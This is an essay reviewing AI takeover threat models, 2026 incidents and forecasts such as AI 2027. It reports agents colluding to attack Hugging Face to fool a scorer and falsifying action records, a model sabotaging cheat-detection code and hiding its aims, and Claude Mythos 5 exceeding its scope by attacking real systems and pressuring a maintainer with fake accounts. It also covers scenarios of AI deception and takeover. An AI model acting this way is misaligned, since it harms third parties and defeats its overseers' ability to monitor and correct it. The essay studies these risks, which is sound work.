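The best evidence on whether AI systems game their scores comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face.

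In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they wanted to know how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Many knew they were going beyond their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

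This is very close to step 4 of Cotra's story, except that some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. They often had little to lose, because they had almost run out of budget or thought they had already spoiled their result. At least one, though, agreed to end its run with a very large budget left. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on an AI model to sort the transcripts, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail.

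Cheating on a test is very different from wanting to take over, so it matters what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the original tasks. In 12 per cent of trials it sabotaged code meant to help detect cheating. When it was asked a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved hiding its real aims about half the time.

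When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The experiment supports Cotra's worry that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but it also shows that a simple change to training can largely prevent this. The researchers had pointed the model towards the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find them on its own.

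### Awareness of being tested

Models hold a good deal of accurate information about themselves. Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of hard questions on topics such as its design and training. By 2026 models also reasoned about whether they were being tested, but their conclusions could be badly wrong.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it could reach was simulated.

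Researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

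Another Claude model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It eventually noticed its mistake and stopped the attack, but when researchers reran the model, it usually carried on.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

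Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

Cotra's story requires a model that understands its situation much better than OpenAI's agents or Mythos 5 appeared to. Alex knows its training and its graders at least as well as Magma's engineers do. OpenAI's agents put great effort into deceiving a check that didn't exist, and Mythos 5 believed, or at least wrote, that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it judged its situation poorly, and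 such a model would also struggle to tell when a takeover could succeed. If it was making an excuse, then what a model writes about being in a test is unreliable evidence of what it knows.

### Good behaviour only under observation

Anthropic also built a simulated version of a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. AISI likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

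Cotra predicted in 2022 that such improvements would be ambiguous, for the same reason as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This was true, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the harm was real.

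Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is one small direct sign that behaviour depends on observation. Anthropic's tests before release also failed to reveal how badly the model could behave, but they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. That omission is enough to explain the failure without supposing that the model was hiding anything.

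At least 20 per cent of the OpenAI agents in the transcripts clearly aimed to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and didn't seem to be trying to alter their private reasoning, where they discussed all this openly. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but only three to six considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did.

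This evidence does little to support the idea of a model that has long been deceiving its developers. It is also weaker evidence against that idea than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did much of the analysis, had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### Seeking power

In the 2026 incidents, models sought resources that nobody had meant to give them. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour, 66 showed interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Two days later, agents gained administrator rights over a system through which OpenAI supplied them with software. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for an account it needed and published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of those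 systems to get into a security company's database. These cases support the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal, since the models were only trying to pass a test.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents in its four incidents, and some of the models had tried to stop. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. A model that breaks into a company to finish a day's exercise is dangerous, but it has no evident reason to make long-term plans to gain power.

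OpenAI's agents came closer to having lasting aims. The agent that started the main message board handed its research to another agent with the same task and more budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The project continued after individual agents stopped because they wrote things down for each other. Alex's goals are stored in its own network, whereas a group of agents might preserve a goal in shared messages, even if no member would pursue it for long alone. The goal of OpenAI's agents was still to pass the test.

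In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She thinks agents will probably be capable of running such an operation within six months.

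One reader considered ways of seizing physical power, from robots to nuclear weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra's six months apply only to the hidden operation. A third asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection.

Nobody has a measure for "50% of the way". Scale and cooperation have clearly increased, but Cotra's path to takeover also needs agents that set out to deceive people and that want something after the test is over. She grants that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. That is plausible as a claim about their abilities, but it assumes a motive that she and her fellow investigators rarely found.

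## Writing a scenario with dates and numbers: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts dates on almost everything. It starts in mid-2025 and moves forward a few months at a time, with figures for computing power, revenue and the speed of research. Readers can therefore check whether events are running ahead of it or behind, which they can't do with Cotra's story about Alex because it has no dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy", whereas Cotra was working out what follows from a set of assumptions, some of which she didn't endorse.

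### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, first tried the method in August 2021, in "What 2026 looks like". He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He got many things wrong. AI propaganda, for example, has been less effective than he feared. But more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted that models would reason in steps before answering, that developers would use more computation for each answer, that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that training a single model would cost $100 million.

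Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and wrote another the same way. They extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which participants act out the scenario), and took comments from more than 100 people. They also published separate forecasts on questions such as when AI would outperform the best programmers and what goals it might acquire. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

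AI 2027 says its writers did not aim for any particular ending. The first ending they reached was a disaster, so they also wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

*AI 2027* is harder to get right than the 2021 scenario, which mostly extended existing trends. It also extends trends for about two years, but then AI begins to improve itself at an unprecedented speed. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go.

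### The plot and its assumptions

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centres and trains a series of models to do AI research. Agent-1 automates much of OpenBrain's coding in 2026, and China responds by merging its own AI projects. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, and by the autumn Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, the story leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending they do, because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Once robots can run the economy, the AIs kill everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown"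 ending the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read. Even then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, power goes to fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials, which Scott Alexander thinks could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

Three assumptions carry this plot:

- **AI speeds up AI research.** By the end of 2026 in the scenario, AI makes research on AI software go 1.9 times as fast, and the speed-up grows with each new model.
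- **The companies race, and so do the countries.** OpenBrain is only 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, so its leaders think they can't afford to pause.
- **The AI's goals go wrong before anyone can be sure of it.** Training gives Agent-1 "drives", such as a tendency to present its results in the best possible light. Its developers can't tell whether it values honesty or is only honest about things they can check.

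If AI did not speed up research, the same events might take decades and people would have much more time to respond. If the AIs' goals did not go wrong, the race would still produce a very powerful company or state, but the AIs would have no reason to kill anyone.

### The first grades

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

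| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. A plain average of the 15 numerical predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so that average mostly reflects how fast companies bought chips. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives 58 to 66 per cent.

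*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, gave a more favourable result. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Progress that the scenario expected to take about five months from publication therefore took about six, which is a little over 80 per cent of the predicted pace. But these predictions were the easiest to verify, and probably also the easiest to make, since they looked only a few months ahead.

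The team graded the scenario again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with a central figure of 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

### METR's estimate of research acceleration

The assumption that AI speeds up AI research was the hardest to grade, because outsiders could only guess at what was happening inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published better evidence in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

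METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

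Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The figure of 1.7 is a speed-up in overall AI progress, whereas the scenario's 1.9 is a speed-up in algorithmic progress alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a given speed-up in overall progress requires a larger speed-up in research. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the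 rate of overall progress. By the same arithmetic, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving about 2 to 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026.

The researchers themselves must be working faster still, because they also need computing power for experiments, and that has not grown to match. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to

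√(labour × experiments)

With experiments held fixed, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. In spring, by contrast, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

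### Ahead and behind at once

The 75 per cent pace and the five-month lead are compatible because they measure different things. The 75 per cent is an average of how far revenue, company valuations, public opinion and other measures had progressed since April 2025. The five-month lead is on a single measure, how much AI is currently speeding up progress.

In February this measure had scored worst of all, at 17 per cent. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. That help had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. Much of the swing from last place in February to five months ahead in November therefore comes from better measurement, and the rest from a real acceleration during 2026.

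Reality's lead over the scenario is also far less certain than a figure in months implies. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4 and AI causes 80 per cent of it, AI is making algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast as they would without it, and reality is behind the scenario. The estimate is uncertain partly because METR studied only one company.

Even so, the finding surprised the team behind the scenario. In December 2025 they had replaced its timeline model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Less than three months before METR's report, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. On this measure, the original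 scenario did better than the newer model.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their methods put the research milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because most start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic has reported about itself.

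The second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI being able to do research and on progress then continuing to accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Better AI clearly provides much more research labour than he had thought. But a shortage of computing power could still hold researchers back later, when they have far more labour than they have chips to run experiments on.

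### Politics and society

The team's forecasts about governments and the public have a more mixed record. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this doesn't seem to have happened, though the predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models looks roughly right. The scenario also has OpenBrain secure against criminal gangs and its own insiders by then, but Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure even against AI agents. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public cares about AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no change, although they think AI has become a much bigger topic and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. They had also expected one company to be clearly ahead, but in February they estimated that the leading American companies were at most two months apart.

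FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline forecast, argues in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the political parts of the scenario were prescient. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, and people sympathetic to AI safety later lose their positions. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge then blocked the designation. In the scenario, a model also becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview in almost the same terms in April 2026, and released it to only about 40 organisations.

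The hacking prediction is a clear success because it states a mechanism that turned out to be right. The political parallels are looser. In the story a company removes suspect employees, whereas in reality the government tried to exclude a company. A reader who looks for resemblances in a long, detailed story will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it cannot count the details that were right.

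Forecasters can predict capabilities by extending a curve, but to predict politics they have to guess what a few people will decide, and those people may decide differently because they have read the scenario. A good record of forecasting capabilities is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster can predict how the committee would vote on Agent-4.

### Criticisms and replies

In 2025 one critic went through the original timeline model in detail. It relied heavily on the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together, including the first, take a finite time:

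*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

On this curve, if the first doubling takes five months, AI can do tasks of any length within 50 months, however short the tasks it starts with. The critic argued that Kokotajlo's team had little evidence for the curve and that it fitted past data badly. The team accepted some of the criticisms, changed the write-up and later acknowledged an error in a graph they had circulated. Progress up to the end of 2025 was 66 per cent as fast as that graph showed, but 104 per cent as fast as in a typical fast run of their model.

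The critic was right that the model gave weak support for 2027. Lifland had also distrusted it, and his own median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. The replacement model is still sensitive to the same assumption about the shape of the curve. One user found that with steady doublings, its forecast for automated coding moves back to 2042. The team has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which depends less on that assumption.

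FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay superhuman coders until 2032. The AI 2027 team moved towards this view during 2025, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved it earlier, to mid-2028. In April, FutureSearch also moved its forecast earlier, but only to 2031. This was before METR reported seeing no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

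Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the time horizons using new data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the tasks that AI completes in real work at these companies are more than 100 times shorter than *AI 2027* implies, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. This is the best evidence against the scenario's picture of AI working alone on very long projects. It conflicts less with METR's finding, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks that people connect. But Agent-4 has to run research with hardly any human help, which it couldn't do if it depended on people to connect its tasks.

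One reader at Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, a believable one about steady progress and another in which AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Accurate predictions in the first don't show that the second is right. METR's report weakens this objection somewhat, because the acceleration that is supposed to connect the two stories seems to have begun. The same reader found it absurd that in the hopeful ending nearly everyone loses their job and nobody minds because they get welfare. That objection seems fair, and mass unrest could change the plot well before the end by forcing governments to restrain the companies.

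Other people have dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. OpenBrain is fictional, and Alexander made the text read like a story. But the authors also treated it as a forecast by publishing a spreadsheet of predictions, marking it a year later, and offering prizes for better scenarios. The criticism is stronger against the endings. The authors can cite trends to support the events of 2025 and 2026, but they have only their own reasoning and the war games to support a treaty between two superintelligences.

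The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, which is different from the median, the date by which they thought the chances were even. The most common misunderstanding is that they expected it in 2027. Suppose someone gives AGI a 4 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029, and 50 per cent later, thinly spread over many years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and some co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to explain the difference.

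Writing period by period makes the problem worse. If each of ten steps will most likely take a month but could take a year, an author who always chooses the most likely next step will write a story that lasts ten months. In reality, a few steps will probably run late, and hardly any can run early enough to make up for it.

### What dates buy and what they cost

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, readers could see within a year that SWE-bench scores were behind its predictions and revenue was ahead. Kokotajlo also uses the scenario to make new forecasts. He compares it with events so far, estimates how much faster or slower reality is moving, and adjusts the remaining dates to match. Nobody can do this with Christiano's 2019 essay, because readers can't tell whether society is near the beginning of part I or well into it.

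A date that proves wrong can discredit a mechanism that doesn't depend on it. If 2028 arrives and no AI can do research unaided, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary, although racing companies and badly trained systems would be just as dangerous in 2035. The AI 2027 team knew before publication that 2027 was earlier than most of them expected. They kept it because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. They have since put much effort into explaining what they meant. The scenario's detail may also persuade readers more than it should.

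Grading also directs attention to predictions with numbers, such as revenue and benchmark scores. The whole catastrophe depends on the claim that the AI's goals will go wrong, which has no number to check. In February the team marked the passages about how training shapes Agent-1 as correct, but conceded that this had been easy to predict because it was already true when they wrote it. A high overall score therefore mostly reflects the speed of AI development and is little evidence about whether Agent-4 would turn on its makers.

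### AI 2040

In July 2026 most of the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project describes as "The least bad plan we currently know of". Unlike *AI 2027*, which the team insisted in 2025 was not a recommendation, the new scenario is a recommendation, and they cite it when they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The year in its title is 13 years later, which leaves time for governments to negotiate and for researchers to work on safety before anyone builds superintelligence.

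The team separated prediction from advice in its forecasts too. Since August 2026, it has forecast how soon AI would reach each milestone if developers went as fast as technically possible, so a government slowdown would not make those forecasts wrong.

Readers can grade *AI 2027* by comparing it with events, but *AI 2040* describes a plan that governments may ignore. If they do, events will depart from the scenario within months, even if the plan would have worked. A critic therefore has to ask whether each step would work if people took it, for instance whether the United States and China could detect cheating on an agreement. This is closer to the way Christiano tests a training method, by looking for a plausible story in which it fails.

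## Listing and comparing the assumptions of stories

To find out which details of a failure story matter, a reader has to list the assumptions the story depends on and see what happens when each one changes.

### From events to assumptions

The following procedure needs only the text of the story:

1. Write the story as a list of events, one sentence each, and say who or what brings each event about.
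2. For each event, ask what would have prevented it, given everything that happened before.
3. Turn each answer into an assumption and sort it. It may concern technology (what AI can do and how fast it improves), goals (what the systems pursue), competition (what people lose by holding back) or social response (what people notice and do about it).
4. Note whether the author argues for the assumption, merely states it or leaves it out.
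5. Change the assumption and retell the story from that point. If the catastrophe still happens, the assumption affects only the plot.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, for example, people are frightened of the automated factories but keep them running, and this outcome depends on assumptions of all four kinds. They might have stopped if AI had been too poor at long-term planning to give its users a decisive advantage (technology), or if their AI advisers had really been trying to help them (goals). They might also have stopped if the United States and China had each been able to check that the other was stopping (competition), or if voters had preferred military weakness to the risk (social response).

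Some of a story's assumptions are unstated. In part II of *What failure looks like*, automated systems turn on people after a shock. DeepMind's safety team points out in *Threat Model Literature Review* that a law requiring humans to make military decisions might give people some physical defence. The story therefore assumes that governments don't pass such a law or don't enforce it.

Other writers list most of their assumptions themselves. Cohen and colleagues give seven under which an advanced AI would probably interfere with its own reward. Suppose developers reward an AI for keeping a room at a certain temperature, which a sensor measures. The AI's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward depends on the temperature, and that it depends on the number the sensor shows. A capable AI could run an experiment to tell them apart, discover that only the number matters, and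 tamper with the sensor. The assumptions include that the AI plans over the long term, that it investigates when it is uncertain, and that it gives up little by running the experiment. DeepMind's team found the list easy to argue with, which is a strength, but thought the assumption about long-term planning was far from obvious.

### Changing Christiano's story one assumption at a time

Christiano ends his 2021 story with several ways to vary it, so it makes a good test of the procedure.

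The first assumption is about speed. If the story's three-year transition took only three months, people would hardly have time to discover a fraud, fix it and come to trust the fix. The middle of the story would disappear, and Christiano thinks the result would be much scarier. If the transition took 30 years, the ending would be less plausible. In the original, people can improve their sensors only by thinking of new ways machines could fool them, which is far too slow to keep up with the automated economy. With ten times as long, they might keep up or solve alignment. The speed also depends partly on politics, since rivalry between the United States and China could hurry adoption and regulation could delay it.

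Christiano describes two goals that the same training might produce instead of the goal of making things look good to people. A system might care only about the data that reaches one particular copy of itself, so it would only need to seize the computers that run that copy. Or it might be deceptively aligned, and then it would only have to stop people from taking its resources back. Neither system has to capture every important sensor at once, so the strangest part of the ending is no longer necessary. Failure would usually come earlier, and adding more cameras would do much less to prevent it. But Christiano thinks these versions leave more technical options for avoiding failure.

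A less competent society would change the plot most. If the institutions that correct fraud broke down early, nobody would build the vast system of audits and sensors, so the machines would have no such system to capture. Christiano thought this version was worth writing but didn't write it.

How the AI works internally matters less. Christiano expects much the same story whether the systems rely heavily on explicit planning or hardly at all.

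Catastrophe would therefore still occur, by another route, if the AI had different goals or society were less competent. It might well not occur if takeoff were slow. Someone who wants to refute the threat model should argue about takeoff speed and about whether alignment research would succeed in the time available. The silent capture of the sensors is easier to dispute, but the threat model doesn't depend on it.

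### Seven scenarios and three variables

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios. Five were the sudden takeover in *Superintelligence*, both parts of *What failure looks like*, Christiano's 2021 story and Critch's Production Web. The sixth was Critch's "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. In the seventh, by Kokotajlo, AI progresses quickly but without a sudden jump, and one system buys enough computing power to pull ahead of its rivals and defeat everyone.

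Clarke and Martin separated the scenarios with three variables: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. If each variable had only two values, three of the scenarios would look identical. Part I of *What failure looks like*, the 2021 story and the Production Web all have gradual progress, many systems and outer misalignment. They differ in how poorly the training signal matches what people want.

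Clarke and Martin pictured the signal as a window through which the machines see the world. In part I the window is wide, taking in so many measures of human welfare that machines can hardly hurt people without worsening some of them. It is narrower in the 2021 story, and in the Production Web it shows little except output. When the window is narrow, fewer measures have to look good, so machines can seize control sooner and with less skill. More accidents happen along the way because training penalises fewer of them, so competition must be fiercer to explain why people carry on regardless. Clarke and Martin guessed that there was about an even chance that the machines in part I would leave some people alone, but they saw extinction as the only likely outcome in the Production Web.

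Observers can therefore look for a run of serious accidents, which would fit the Production Web better than part I. But this test only works if companies deploy systems that can't yet foresee that an accident will get them shut down. If AI plans far ahead from the start, the factory and the auditor in the 2021 story would both delay their fraud until nobody could punish it, and people would see few warning shots in any of these stories.

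### What a slow story has to explain

A sudden takeover leaves people no time to respond, but in a slow one they keep using dangerous systems for years, and the writer has to explain why. In a second post, Clarke and Martin therefore compared the scenarios on four more points: which decisions people must get wrong, how strong the competitive pressure is, what abilities the AI needs for a takeover, and how far short-term patches keep working. Less of one factor can be offset by more of another. For example, if competition is weak and people decide well, catastrophe requires a more capable AI or a problem that is harder to patch.

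Patches are most dangerous when they work only until AI systems become too capable, because people gain confidence from each repair and hand over more power. If patches work at every level of ability, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, accidents keep happening and people may stop building such systems. Clarke and Martin thought that training AI on human judgements was heading for the case where patches work for a while and then fail, which is also the case in Christiano's 2021 story.

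They offered two analogies for competitive pressure. States built nuclear weapons but didn't use them in every war where they might have helped, whereas the world kept burning fossil fuels after evidence of climate change appeared. Which analogy fits AI depends on how soon the harm follows the profit and on who suffers it. A company will quickly notice and suffer if its AI robs its own customers, but it may never suffer if its AI slightly weakens everybody's control over the economy.

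The abilities an AI needs for takeover depend on where it starts. A system that begins with nothing has to be very good at persuasion or hacking, whereas one that already runs factories and drones can be less capable. Nobody knows how large an advantage a system needs to take over. Economic reasoning suggests that it would first need a substantial share of the world's resources, but Hitler had almost none in 1920 and controlled much of Europe some 20 years later.

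Changing these variables also produced new stories. In "automated war", AI systems faithfully defend the countries that own them but misjudge each other's strength and fight ruinous wars they have already committed to.

### Causes and paths

In 2022, DeepMind's safety team sorted ten threat models by their technical cause and the path from that cause to catastrophe. The technical cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or harmful interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. A story doesn't belong to the second path just because it includes many AI systems, since the team expected every realistic future to have many.

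Half of the models combine both causes with power-seeking: Carlsmith's, Cotra's, Ngo's, part II of *What failure looks like*, and one of Shah's. This model of Shah's treats any training method as a search through a huge number of programs, so it would still apply if the method changed, but it gives little indication of how likely the danger is with a particular method. Two others, by Soares and by Evan Hubinger, start from goal misgeneralisation alone. Hubinger's adds an easily overlooked assumption about whether different training runs produce much the same network, though he argues that deceptive alignment is likely in either case.

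Cohen's model leads from specification gaming to power-seeking. The Production Web and part I of *What failure looks like* lead from specification gaming to interacting systems. The team had to decide where to place part I, because Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined some power-seeking in it.

That left two empty cells. No model led from goal misgeneralisation, with or without specification gaming, to catastrophe through interacting systems. The following story could fill the cell without specification gaming. During a calm decade, companies train AI systems to supply whatever people need, and the systems learn to follow prices, which then track need well. A war breaks the link between prices and need. Each system keeps competently following prices, and food moves away from the people who can't pay. Nobody can switch the systems off because they also run the hospitals and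 the power grid. No system seeks power, and the training feedback had no flaws.

The categories are less clear-cut than a grid suggests. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later comparison of risk models, disputes the placement of Cohen's model and considers it closer to goal misgeneralisation. This is reasonable if the sensor is accurate throughout training, because the feedback then rewards the right behaviour and the AI goes wrong only when it later acts on the other hypothesis. If the AI tampers during training and earns reward for it, the failure is specification gaming.

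The team's own consensus threat model also includes both causes, with goal misgeneralisation somewhat more important. In this scenario, training produces a system that chooses plans by their consequences and seeks power. Deceptive alignment hides this from its developers, tools for inspecting networks aren't good enough to reveal it, and influential people fail to respond to warning shots. The closest published threat model is Cotra's.

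One reader objected that this assumes too much. They argued that human feedback already rewards AI for misleading people, so a disaster could follow without any plan to seize power, and that a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable. When another reader doubted that deception alone could be that dangerous, the objector answered that AI systems that happen to deceive people in ways that gain power would earn more money, and companies would use more of them. This answer replaces an assumption about the AI's goals with one about competition.

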